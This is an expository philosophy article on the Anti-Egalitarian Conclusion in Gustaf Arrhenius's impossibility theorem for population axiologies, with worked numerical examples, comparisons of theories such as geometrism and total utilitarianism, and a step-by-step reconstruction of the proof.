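# The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion in Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems

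## What the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion says

The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is the claim that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal population of the same size whose members are worse off on average. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius set out six conditions for an acceptable ranking of populations and proved that no ranking meets all six. One of the conditions is that the ranking avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

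The ranking at issue is a population axiology, an ordering of possible populations by the relation "at least as good as". The populations may differ in size and in who their members are, as two possible futures usually do. Arrhenius takes the ordering to be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) and complete (of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other). An axiology is welfarist if it ranks populations only by people's welfare.

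Welfare here means how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. It is measured over a lifetime rather than a year because the length of a life affects how well it goes, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) point out in *In Defense of Welfarism*. A life with no good or bad components has neutral welfare. A better life has positive welfare and is worth living, and a worse one has negative welfare. Hedonists would typically put the neutral point at a life without pleasure or pain. Other theories of welfare may put it elsewhere, but the definitions below work with any of them.

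Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare, and average utilitarianism by that sum divided by the number of people. Suppose three people each have a welfare of 6. If a fourth person with a welfare of 2 is added and the others are unaffected, the total rises from 18 to 20 while the average falls from 6 to 5. Total utilitarianism therefore counts the addition as an improvement, and average utilitarianism counts it as a loss. When two populations are the same size, though, the one with the higher total also has the higher average, so the two theories rank them the same way, as Arrhenius notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Future Generations* (2000). Averaging welfare also requires measuring it on at least an interval scale, which allows comparisons of differences in welfare as well as levels.

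Total utilitarianism implies what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very high welfare, some population of lives barely worth living is better. A million people at welfare 100 have a total of 100 million, and 200 million people at welfare 1 have twice that. However high the first population's welfare is, a large enough population at 1 has a greater total. Much of population axiology is a search for a ranking that avoids this result without creating other problems, but some attempts have objectionable implications about equality. Theodore Sider's geometrism, which gives each further positive life a smaller weight, counting from the best off down, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

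### The definition

In one population of three people, everyone has a welfare of 6. In another population of three, the levels are 12, 2 and 1. The first has a total welfare of 18 and an average of 6, while the second has a total of 15 and an average of 5. An axiology that ranks the second population above the first implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

Arrhenius gives the conclusion a formal statement as well as an informal one. Write *v*(*a*) for the number that represents the welfare of life *a*. The formal version then asserts that there are populations A and B, each with *n* members, such that all members of A have the same welfare, at least one member of B has lower welfare than another, B is better than A, and

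$$\frac{v(a_1)+\dots+v(a_n)}{n} > \frac{v(b_1)+\dots+v(b_n)}{n}.$$

An axiology implies the conclusion if it ranks the unequal population as better in even one pair that fits the description, however sensible its other rankings are. To avoid the conclusion, it must never rank the unequal population as better in such a pair, whatever the populations' size or welfare levels. If its ranking is complete, it must therefore always rank the equal population as at least as good. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, states the condition in this positive form and calls it "mildly egalitarian".

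Arrhenius's informal version of the conclusion requires the lower average welfare to be positive, but his formal version does not. For example, (−2, −2, −2) has a total of −6 and (4, −5, −8) has a total of −9, so only the formal version covers this pair. This difference can affect whether a theory counts as implying the conclusion. An axiology that ranks populations only by how many lives are worth living avoids the informal version but implies the formal one. It never ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with a higher, positive average, because every life in the equal population is worth living. But it ranks (4, −5, −8), which has one life worth living, above (−2, −2, −2), which has none. Arrhenius may not have intended the formal version to be broader, since he states his assumption that numbers can represent welfare only for positive lives. The difference does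 not affect the theorem, because its proof applies the condition only to populations whose members all have positive welfare.

### Ng's principle and what Arrhenius changed

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) had already proposed a principle of this kind, under the name Non-Antiegalitarianism, in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* Hyde (2023) quotes the original wording in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*. It compares two alternatives with "the same set of individuals". Under the principle, one alternative is better, other things being equal, if everyone in it enjoys the same level of utility and its total utility is higher.

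Ng used the principle to argue against Parfit's hope of finding a "Theory X", a theory of beneficence that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and other unacceptable results. He combined it with the Mere Addition Principle, on which adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. The blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* reproduces his example. Population A has a billion people with an average of a billion units of utility each. A+ has the same people at the same levels, plus a billion trillion more at 1 unit each. E has the same people as A+, but all at 1.01 units. By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is no worse than A. The average in A+ is about 1.001, so E has a higher total and perfect equality, and is therefore better than A+ by Non-Antiegalitarianism. Hence E, in which every life is barely worth living, is no worse than A. Ng counts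 this as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion and accepts it.

Arrhenius restates the principle as the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle and drops the requirement that the populations contain the same individuals. In this version, a perfectly equal population is better than any unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Arrhenius remarks that Ng's own discussion also appeals to cases with different people, so the change follows how Ng uses the principle, if not how he words it. For the theorem, Arrhenius uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the equal population not be worse.

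Dropping the same-individuals clause makes the principle more demanding, because it then applies to more pairs, while replacing "better" with "not worse" makes it less demanding. Avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is therefore strictly weaker than Arrhenius's version of the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle but, read literally, not weaker than Ng's. An axiology on which all populations are equally good illustrates the second change. It ranks (6, 6, 6) level with (12, 2, 1), so it violates the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle but avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Nobody holds such a view, but a weaker condition is still useful in an impossibility theorem because it gives opponents less to deny.

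### What the condition leaves open

The condition applies only when the equal population has the higher total welfare. An axiology may rank either (6, 6, 6), with a total of 18, or (17, 2, 2), with a total of 21, higher, so the condition never requires giving up total welfare for the sake of equality. It also does not apply when the totals are equal. Someone could rank populations of the same size by total welfare and break ties in favor of the more unequal one. This person likes inequality for its own sake and ranks (12, 4, 2) above (6, 6, 6), but still avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion because they never rank a population above one of the same size with a higher total.

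The condition also does not compare populations of different sizes. It does not settle whether (6, 6, 6) is better than (12, 2, 1, 1), and other principles are needed to connect it with questions about how many people there should be. It also does not apply to two unequal populations, because the definition requires one population to be perfectly equal. For example, an axiology could rank (12, 2, 1) above (7, 6, 5), which is nearly equal and has the same total as (6, 6, 6), without that ranking alone implying the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

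Even people who are not egalitarians can accept the condition. A total utilitarian gives equality no value in itself, but accepts the condition because the equal population has more total welfare (18 rather than 15). An average utilitarian accepts it because the equal population's average is higher (6 rather than 5). Egalitarians have a further reason to accept it, because they value equality itself. The condition excludes only theories on which an unequal distribution can make up for a loss in total welfare. Arrhenius has this combination in mind when he writes in his dissertation of "an untenable anti-egalitarianism".

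### An argument in two steps

One can also argue for the condition from simpler principles. Sharing the total of 15 in (12, 2, 1) equally among the three people gives (5, 5, 5). The best-off person loses 7, and the other two gain 3 and 4. This is an improvement if equality matters at all, and changes nothing of value if it doesn't, so (5, 5, 5) is at least as good as (12, 2, 1). Raising everyone from 5 to 6 is plainly better, so by transitivity (6, 6, 6) is better than (12, 2, 1). The same argument works for any pair the condition covers, by equalising the unequal population at its average and then raising everyone to the higher level of the equal population.

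The argument proves more than the theorem needs, since it concludes that the equal population is *better*, which is the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Anyone who accepts that an equal population may be worse must reject one of the argument's premises, and it has more premises than are apparent from its two steps.

The first step assumes a mild aversion to inequality, on which a perfectly equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size and total welfare. In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, Arrhenius expects most people to agree that the equal population is better, since the two differ only in equality. Total utilitarians consider them equally good, which is enough for the argument because it requires only "at least as good". The step does not hold under Geometrism, which gives the gains of the worse off less weight than the losses of the best off.

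The second step uses Arrhenius's Dominance Principle, according to which, if two populations are the same size and every person in one has higher welfare than any person in the other, the first is better. The principle hardly needs defence when both populations contain the same people, since everyone gains. But it also covers populations with no members in common. Then nobody gains in the move from 5 to 6, because the people who exist at 6 replace different people who would have existed at 5. Calling that better assumes that it doesn't matter who the people are. Ng's same-individuals clause, taken literally, would have made this assumption unnecessary at the second step.

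The first step also relies on indifference to identity. Suppose an axiology adds up welfare but counts one person, for example a king, three times. With the king at 12, the unequal population scores 36 + 2 + 1 = 39. Equalised at 5 it scores 25, and even at 6 it scores only 30. This axiology implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion solely because it gives extra weight to the king's welfare, without valuing inequality as such. The usual way to exclude it is anonymity, the requirement that two distributions be equally good if they contain the same welfare levels and differ only in who has which. Blackorby and colleagues rightly treat anonymity as a further assumption on top of welfarism, since the axiology that favours the king also depends only on welfare. In their version, people exchange their other characteristics along with their welfare, which answers the objection that someone hard-working,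 for example, might have a claim to special treatment.

The argument uses transitivity to connect its steps. It also assumes that different people's welfare is comparable, that average welfare is meaningful, and that a life at exactly the average level is possible. Most writers on the subject accept all of this. The serious disagreement is likely to be about the first step.

### Who endorses it

In a footnote, Arrhenius collects statements supporting the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Ng calls it "extremely compelling". Christoph Fehige compares a world with more utility, equally distributed, to one with less, unequally distributed, and asks of the first, "how can it fail to be better?" It is more charitable to read this question as comparing worlds with equally large populations, though the quotation doesn't state that condition. Without it, Fehige's reasoning would imply that a vast,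 equal population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a small, slightly unequal one of excellent lives, provided the vast population had more total utility. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, in a 1997 article, hold that all ethically attractive principles satisfy "weak inequality aversion". This supports only the first step of the argument, not the whole principle, though few who accept the first step will reject the second.

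The agreement carries some weight because these writers disagree about much else. Ng accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson would give up the Mere Addition Principle to avoid it, and Fehige thinks it wrong in itself to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference. Erik Carlson (1998), in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, treats Ng's conflict as a choice between three unappealing options and finds one of them less unattractive than its reputation suggests. Arrhenius does not list Carlson among the supporters of the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. In the dissertation, Arrhenius cites Carlson's article for its discussion of rejecting mere addition, which allows one to keep the principle but is not an argument for it.

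In correspondence with Arrhenius, Parfit suggested that the principle might not be convincing if the good things in life are of much worse quality in the equal population than in the unequal one. Arrhenius replies that we can suppose that the good things are of the same quality in both populations, and only more evenly spread in the equal one.

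## Which theories imply it and which avoid it

Arrhenius's main example of a theory that implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is geometrism. It is a compromise theory, which means it behaves like total utilitarianism when few people exist and like average utilitarianism when many do. Under another compromise theory, proposed by Thomas Hurka, adding a happy person can make the world worse if that person is less happy than average. James Hudson objected that the morality of creating a happy hermit, who never meets anyone, would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He argued that every compromise theory has this flaw. Sider (1991) constructed geometrism, in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, to show that a compromise theory can avoid it, but he did not recommend geometrism.

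### How geometrism works

Geometrism puts the lives with positive or zero welfare in one list, $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$, from the best off down. It puts the lives with negative welfare in another, $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_m$, from the worst off up. For some constant *k* between 0 and 1, the value of the population is

$$GV = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,k^{i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,k^{j-1}.$$

The first life on each list has a weight of 1, the second *k*, the third *k*², and so on. Sider's formula divides by powers of a constant *r* greater than 1, so *k* is 1/*r*.

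Geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because the weights on a list never add up to more than 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.99 the limit is 100, so a population at welfare 1 can't score more than 100, however large it is. Two people at welfare 100 score 199.

Geometrism also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle. If someone at welfare 5 joins a population with levels (9, 6, 3), the list becomes (9, 6, 5, 3). The level in third place rises from 3 to 5, and the 3 moves to a new fourth place. No place has a lower level than before, and the new place adds a positive amount, so the score rises. The same happens wherever the newcomer goes on the list.

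These weights also favour the best off. With *k* = 0.5, the unequal pair (14, 4) scores 14 + 2 = 16, while (10, 10) scores 10 + 5 = 15. The equal pair has more total welfare, 20 rather than 18, but geometrism ranks it lower. This is because, in a move from (10, 10) to (14, 4), the better-off person's gain of 4 counts in full, while the other's loss of 6 counts as only 3.

Sider thought that the most plausible versions would have *r* close to 1, and so *k* just below 1. This helps in small populations. With *k* = 0.99, (10, 10) scores 19.90 and (14, 4) only 17.96. But it doesn't help in large populations, because the weights still shrink to almost nothing further down the list. If 500 people have a welfare of 51 and another 500 have a welfare of 1, the first 500 places carry more than 99% of the total weight, and the population scores about 5,067. A thousand people at 50 score about 5,000.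 Geometrism therefore ranks an average of 26, very unequally distributed, above an equal 50. Moving *k* closer to 1 only moves the problem to larger populations. With *k* = 0.999, the ranking is the same if each group is ten times as large.

### The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion

Geometrism also implies a stronger result, which Arrhenius calls the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for every equal population of two or more people with positive welfare, there is a better unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare.

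The proof starts with two people, both at a positive level *u*. Their population has the value *u* + *uk*. Now raise one of them by *x* and lower the other by a larger amount *z*, but keep the second life worth living. The new value is (*u* + *x*) + (*u* − *z*)*k*, and the difference is

$$GV(B) - GV(A) = x - zk.$$

Geometrism counts the change as an improvement if the gain *x* is greater than *zk*, and the change lowers total welfare if *x* is less than the loss *z*. Since *k* is less than 1, some values of *x* always satisfy both conditions. In the example with *k* = 0.5, the loss was 6, so any gain between 3 and 6 would have satisfied both. With *k* = 0.99, the gain must be between 5.94 and 6. Geometrism then ranks (15.95, 4) above (10, 10), but total welfare is only 0.05 lower.

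Arrhenius extends the result to larger populations by making the same change to two of their members. A much smaller gain can then outweigh the loss, because the person who loses drops to the bottom of a long list. With a thousand people at welfare 50, and again with *k* = 0.99, the last place has a weight of about 0.00004. If one person falls from 50 to 1 and another rises from 50 to 50.003, the change is an improvement under geometrism.

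The proof requires the loser's life to stay worth living because a person who fell below zero would move to the other list, which starts with the worst off. Geometrism therefore favours equality among negative lives. With *k* = 0.5, (−2, −2) scores −3, and (−1, −4), which has a lower average, scores −4.5. When two populations of the same size contain only negative lives, an equal one always ranks above an unequal one with a lower average.

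This protection disappears when an unequal population contains both happy and unhappy lives. For example, ten people at −1 have a total welfare of −10, while nine people at −2 and one at +7 have a total of −11, so the equal population has the higher average. With *k* = 0.5, however, the equal population scores about −2 and the mixed population about +3. The one happy person is first on the positive list and counts in full, while the nine unhappy people have a combined weight of just under 2. Only the formal version of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion covers this case, because the mixed population's average is negative.

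Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with a related argument about a world crowded with people living in illness and pain. Geometrism implies that adding one more such life, together with one barely worth living, would improve this world, because the new miserable life has almost no weight and the one barely worth living has a weight of 1.

Sider gave two reasons for not advocating geometrism. One is that it "generates rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice". The other is that a version of Hudson's hermit problem recurs, since whether equality between two hermits is better can depend on someone they never meet. Suppose someone can create two hermits, either both at welfare 6 or one at 8 and one at 1. If nobody else ever exists and *k* = 0.5, the equal pair is better, by 9 to 8.5. If there was also one ancient Egyptian, at welfare 7, the unequal pair is better, by 11.75 to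 11.5. The ranking reverses because the Egyptian comes after a hermit at 8 on the list but before hermits at 6.

Pivato (2018) shows in *Rank-additive population axiology* that choosing different weights can't fix geometrism. Pivato studies theories that, like geometrism, order people by welfare, give each a value that depends on their place, and add up the values. These theories also treat a person who never exists like one with neutral welfare. In the simplest case, each place has a fixed positive weight, and no sequence of weights gives a theory that both avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and is averse to inequality. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires the weights for positive lives to shrink quickly enough, from the best off down, that their sum stays finite. Aversion to inequality requires that the weights never shrink in that direction, because otherwise taking welfare from a worse-off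 person and giving it to a better-off one could be an improvement.

To avoid the problem, Pivato requires aversion to inequality only among lives outside a band just above neutral. In one of the examples, the band ends at a welfare of 1. The resulting theory favours equality among lives better than that, but it still ranks (0.9, 0.01) above (0.5, 0.5), so it implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion for lives barely worth living. This seems to me at most a partial repair, though the conclusion may seem less troubling at these levels of welfare than at 50.

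### Other theories that imply it

As *k* approaches 0, geometrism's ranking of positive lives approaches that of maximax, which depends only on the welfare of the best-off person. Maximax ranks (14, 4) above (10, 10). It also implies the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, because it ranks any equal population below one in which one person is slightly better off, however much worse off everyone else is. In the dissertation, Arrhenius mentions maximax only to illustrate how a theory can go wrong about equality.

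The Lexical View is a more serious proposal, which Roger Crisp attributes to James Griffin and regards as a plausible way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It modifies total utilitarianism by adding that enough lives above some high level of welfare are worth more than any number of lives below some low level. Suppose the high level is 80, the low level is 10, and 100 lives are enough. One population has 100 people at 81 and 9,900 people at 1, for an average of 1.8. Another has 10,000 people at 9. The Lexical View ranks the first population higher, even though the second has five times as much total welfare, because no number of lives at 9 can outweigh the hundred at 81.

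Arrhenius doubts that the view is consistent. It doesn't cover lives between the two levels, so presumably total utilitarianism would rank them. Enough middling lives would then be better than the hundred excellent ones, and enough poor lives better than the middling ones. By transitivity, enough poor lives would be better than the excellent ones, which contradicts the view. A defender could block one of these steps, but the view would still imply the anti-egalitarian ranking, because that ranking compares excellent lives directly with poor ones. Arrhenius also doubts that Griffin holds the view, and reads him as denying that such different lives have a meaningful average.

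Some theories imply the conclusion because they ignore certain people. Strict presentism counts only the welfare of people who exist now. If the first of two people exists now and the second will be born later, it ranks (10, 1) above (6, 6) because it compares only the first person's welfare, even though the total is 11 rather than 12. If only the second person existed now, it would rank (6, 6) higher. Like the axiology that counts a king three times, strict presentism has no preference for inequality as such, but it violates anonymity, which Arrhenius calls Neutrality.

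In the dissertation, Arrhenius objects to presentism with the case of a country that can adopt an energy policy with a slight benefit for present people. The policy's waste would make future people miserable, and without the policy, different future people would have very good lives. Arrhenius argues that favouring the policy violates the Inequality Aversion Condition, on which equality is always at least as good as inequality if the inequality leaves enough people badly off. This condition is weaker than a requirement to avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which Arrhenius does not use against presentism. With suitable numbers, though, the case also produces that conclusion. If the policy puts 500 present people at welfare 51 and 500 future people at 1, and everyone would be at 50 without it, strict presentism favours the policy. This holds whether the theory adds up or averages present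 people's welfare, since every present person is better off.

Two related views can give the same result. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose, who in this example are the present people. Actualism counts only people who exist at some time in the actual world. It favours the policy over the equal outcome if the country in fact chooses a third option, so that neither group of future people ever exists.

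Giving future people some weight does not necessarily avoid the conclusion. Partha Dasgupta suggested, as an illustration, that the welfare of existing people might count twice as much as that of potential people. If only the first person exists now, a simple weighted sum gives (10, 1) a score of 21 and (6, 6) a score of 18.

### Theories that avoid it

The table gives the scores of (10, 10) and (14, 4) under the theories that assign each population a number. It uses 0.5 as the constant in the three theories that need one, a critical level of 5, and square roots for the priority view.

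| Theory | (10, 10) | (14, 4) | Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Geometrism | 15 | 16 | implies |
| Maximax | 10 | 14 | implies |
| Strict presentism, if only the first person exists now | 10 | 14 | implies |
| Total utilitarianism | 20 | 18 | avoids |
| Average utilitarianism | 10 | 9 | avoids |
| Ng's theory X′ | 15 | 13.5 | avoids |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | 10 | 8 | avoids |
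| Priority view | 6.32 | 5.74 | avoids |
| Maximin | 10 | 4 | avoids |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | 15 | 11 | avoids |

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, uses two axioms that can test a theory on every pair of populations, not just the one in the table. Minimal Equity corresponds to the first step of the argument for the condition, sharing welfare equally, and Minimal Increasing to the second, raising everyone's welfare. Any transitive ranking that satisfies both axioms therefore avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

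Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism all avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. The total subtracted is the same for populations of the same size, so the theory ranks them by total welfare. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also have a version with a range of critical levels. It leaves some populations of different sizes incomparable, but it still ranks populations of the same size by total welfare.

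Ng's theory X′ multiplies average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, with one term for each person. This multiplier is the same for any two populations of the same size, so X′ ranks the one with the higher average as better. Geometrism uses the same series but multiplies each person's welfare by one of its terms. The two theories therefore give the same score to any population in which everyone has equal welfare, and disagree only when there is inequality. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) defines a broad class of theories solely by how they rank such perfectly equal populations. The class includes both X′ and Geometrism, so belonging to it doesn't settle whether a theory implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

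The priority view gives more weight to a gain in welfare the worse off the person is. In its usual form, it applies a strictly concave function to each person's welfare, so each further unit adds less, and then sums the results. Sharing welfare equally raises this sum, and so does making everyone better off. Arrhenius notes that one could average the results instead, which makes no difference when populations are the same size.

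Maximin ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member. In the unequal population, that person is below the average, which is lower than everyone's welfare in the equal population. Maximin therefore always ranks the equal population higher.

Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's rank-discounted utilitarianism reverses the order of geometrism's list. The worst-off person gets a weight of 1, and the weights shrink from there up to the best off. If the second weight is 1/2, the score of (14, 4) is 4 + 7 = 11. Because the largest weights go to the lowest welfare levels, sharing welfare equally can't lower the score. The weights still have a finite sum, so the theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

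It violates the Mere Addition Principle. Adding a person at welfare 1 to (10, 10) lowers the score from 15 to 8.5, because the newcomer ranks first and this reduces the weights of the other two. Theory X′ and critical-level utilitarianism also violate the principle, while geometrism satisfies it but implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Total utilitarianism satisfies the principle and avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, but it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng's argument shows why no theory can satisfy the principle and avoid both conclusions.

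Negative total utilitarianism avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion but violates the stronger Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. It adds up the welfare of people with negative lives and ignores everyone else, so it counts (10, 10) and (14, 4) as equally good.

Sakamoto constructs a theory that avoids the Anti-Egalitarian, Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. Its score has two parts. The first applies a concave transformation to each person's welfare, adds up the results, and then applies an increasing function with an upper limit to the sum. The second is the geometric mean of people's welfare, or zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative. The geometric mean favours equality. For example, it is 10 for two people who both have welfare 10, and about 7.5 for two people with welfare 14 and 4. Because the first part has an upper limit, a huge population of lives barely worth living can't score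 higher than a sufficiently well-off one. But adding a single person with neutral welfare reduces the second part to zero, however well off everyone else is. By Arrhenius's theorem, the theory must violate at least one of the other three conditions.

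## How it works in the impossibility theorem of 2000

Arrhenius's theorem grew out of the conflict that Ng found between the Mere Addition Principle, the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle and avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion. Replacing the second principle with Arrhenius's weaker condition doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose 1,000 people at welfare 1 are added to ten people at 100, without affecting the ten. If mere addition never makes things worse, the mixed population is at least as good as the original ten. Its average welfare is about 1.98, so by Arrhenius's condition 1,010 people at 2 are at least as good as the mixed population. Raising all of them to 3 is an improvement, so 1,010 people at 3, whose lives are still barely worth living, are better than ten at 100. The same argument works for a larger or happier starting population, because adding enough people at 1 always brings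 the average below 2.

Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and keep the egalitarian condition must therefore give up mere addition. Many philosophers are willing to do so. Ng advises those who reject the Repugnant Conclusion to drop the Mere Addition Principle. Parfit wrote in a referee report on Arrhenius's paper that most people "find it easy to believe" that an addition makes things worse if the extra lives are only just worth living.

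Giving up the principle has counterintuitive consequences. Arrhenius points out in the dissertation that under Ng's theory X′ with *k* = 0.99, adding a billion people to a billion others makes the world worse even if the newcomers are 75 per cent as well off. Theories of this kind also tend to imply the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Suppose one person exists, at welfare 11. Adding nine people at 1 lowers the average to 2, while adding one person at −3 lowers it only to 4, so average utilitarianism favours adding the unhappy person. Critical-level utilitarianism has the same problem. With a critical level of 5, adding ten people at 4 counts as −10 and adding one person at −1 counts as −6, so adding the unhappy person is again better.

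Arrhenius therefore drops the Mere Addition Principle and asks whether a theory without it can at least avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.

### The six conditions

The theorem is that no complete and transitive welfarist ranking of populations meets all of these conditions:

- Dominance Principle: of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.
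- Addition Principle: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle: there is a number *n* such that, whoever else exists, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
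- Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion: there is an equal population with very high welfare such that no population with very low positive welfare is better.
- Avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion: it is never better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.
- Avoidance of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

Arrhenius introduced the Addition Principle and knew of no welfarist theory in the literature that violates it. The principle holds that if a theory counts an addition of people as bad, it must count a larger addition of people with worse lives as at least as bad. For example, if adding one person at welfare 5 to a population at welfare 10 is bad, adding two people at welfare 4 must be at least as bad. The principle does not imply that any particular addition is bad.

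Arrhenius includes the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle because maximin satisfies the other five conditions. Under maximin, a population with one person at −1 and everyone else at 100 is worse than any population without negative lives, even one where everyone is at 4. The principle requires only that some number of excellent lives, however large, can make up for one slightly bad life.

### The proof

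The conditions guarantee that certain numbers exist but don't specify their values. Because the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, there is some group of *p* people with very high welfare that no population with very low positive welfare surpasses. The Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle guarantees another number, which Arrhenius calls *q*. Suppose that *p* is 10 and *q* is 5, that 100 is a very high level of welfare, that 1, 2, 3 and 4 are very low positive levels, and that −1 is slightly negative. A third number, *m*, can be as large as the argument needs, and 1,500 is enough here.

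The proof compares seven populations. The letters are Arrhenius's, and the sign ∪ joins groups into one population.

| Population | Who is in it | Size | Average welfare |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10 at 100 | 10 | 100 |
| A ∪ B | 10 at 100, 6 at 4 | 16 | 64 |
| A ∪ C | 10 at 100, 1,505 at 3 | 1,515 | 3.64 |
| D | 1,515 at 4 | 1,515 | 4 |
| A ∪ A′ ∪ E | 15 at 100, 1 at −1 | 16 | 93.69 |
| A ∪ A′ ∪ F | 15 at 100, 1,500 at 1 | 1,515 | 1.98 |
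| G | 1,515 at 2 | 1,515 | 2 |

The first half of the proof concerns two ways of enlarging A, by adding B (six people at 4) or C (1,505 people at 3). D is the same size as A ∪ C and perfectly equal, with everyone at 4. No population with very low positive welfare is better than A, so A is at least as good as D. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion first comes in when D is compared with A ∪ C. The average in A ∪ C is about 3.64, lower than in D, so a ranking that avoids the conclusion must count D as at least as good as A ∪ C. By transitivity, A is at least as good as A ∪ C.

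A ∪ B is at least as good as A ∪ C, whether or not adding B makes A worse. If it does, the Addition Principle applies, because C contains more people than B, at a lower level. Adding C is then at least as bad as adding B. If adding B doesn't make A worse, A ∪ B is at least as good as A, which is at least as good as A ∪ C. Arrhenius proves this by contradiction, but the reasoning is the same.

The second half starts from G, in which 1,515 people are at 2. A ∪ A′ ∪ F has the same number of people, with fifteen at 100 and 1,500 at 1, but its average is lower, at about 1.98. By the egalitarian condition again, G must be at least as good as A ∪ A′ ∪ F.

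The next comparison is between A ∪ A′ ∪ F and A ∪ A′ ∪ E. Both contain the same fifteen people at 100, but F adds 1,500 people at 1, while E adds a single person at −1. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, the ranking must count adding the 1,500 people as at least as good as adding the single person.

By the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, A ∪ A′ ∪ E is at least as good as A ∪ B. The reason is that adding five people at 100 and one at −1 to A is at least as good as adding six people at 4. The first half of the proof has already established that A ∪ B is at least as good as A ∪ C. But everyone in A ∪ C has a welfare of 3 or more, and everyone in G has a welfare of 2, so by the Dominance Principle A ∪ C is better than G. Writing ≿ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than", the comparisons form a circle:

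$$G \succsim A\cup A'\cup F \succsim A\cup A'\cup E \succsim A\cup B \succsim A\cup C \succ G.$$

By transitivity, G would be better than itself, which is impossible. No ranking can meet all six conditions.

The argument uses the egalitarian condition for two moves in which a few people lose a lot and many gain a little. In the move from A ∪ C to D, ten people lose 96 each and 1,505 gain 1 each, so total welfare rises by 545. In the move from A ∪ A′ ∪ F to G, fifteen people lose 98 each and 1,500 gain 1 each, so the total rises by only 30. At these welfare levels, the total rises in both moves as long as *m* is greater than 98 times *p* + *q*, which is 1,470 here. If the conditions had set *p* and *q* at half a million each, any *m* above 98 million would have been enough. A theory's defender therefore can't avoid the result by insisting that *p* or *q* must be very large.

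### Dropping the condition

The theorem fails without the egalitarian condition, because maximax, which ranks populations by their best-off member, meets the other five conditions. The Dominance Principle holds because if everyone in one population is better off than anyone in another, its best-off member is too. Adding people can never lower the highest level of welfare, so no addition is bad and the Addition Principle never applies. One person at 100 is better than any number at 4, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a person at 100 and another at −1 is at least as good as adding two people at 4, whoever else exists. Adding people with negative welfare can never produce a higher maximum than adding people with positive welfare.

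In the circle above, G scores 2 under maximax and every other population scores 100. The circle breaks between G and A ∪ A′ ∪ F, where the proof relied on avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The earlier comparison between D and A ∪ C also fails under maximax, but maximax ranks A ∪ B and A ∪ C as equally good regardless.

Other theories play a similar role for other conditions. Total utilitarianism satisfies every condition except avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism, with a critical level above the very low welfare levels, satisfies every condition except avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion.

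Like maximax, geometrism violates the egalitarian condition. It satisfies the Dominance and Addition Principles and avoids the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, but it also violates the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, which in Arrhenius's formal version must hold whatever other people exist. With *k* = 0.5, ten people at 100 score about 199.8, and no number of people at 100 can score 200 or more. Adding more people at 100 therefore raises the score by less than 0.2, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by 1 if nobody else has negative welfare. Adding the person at −1 along with any number of people at 100 thus makes this population worse, while adding people at 4 would make it slightly better.

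The failure still occurs when *k* is closer to 1, but it takes more people. With *k* = 0.99, there must be 917 people at 100, rather than ten, before any number of further people at that level together add less than 1.

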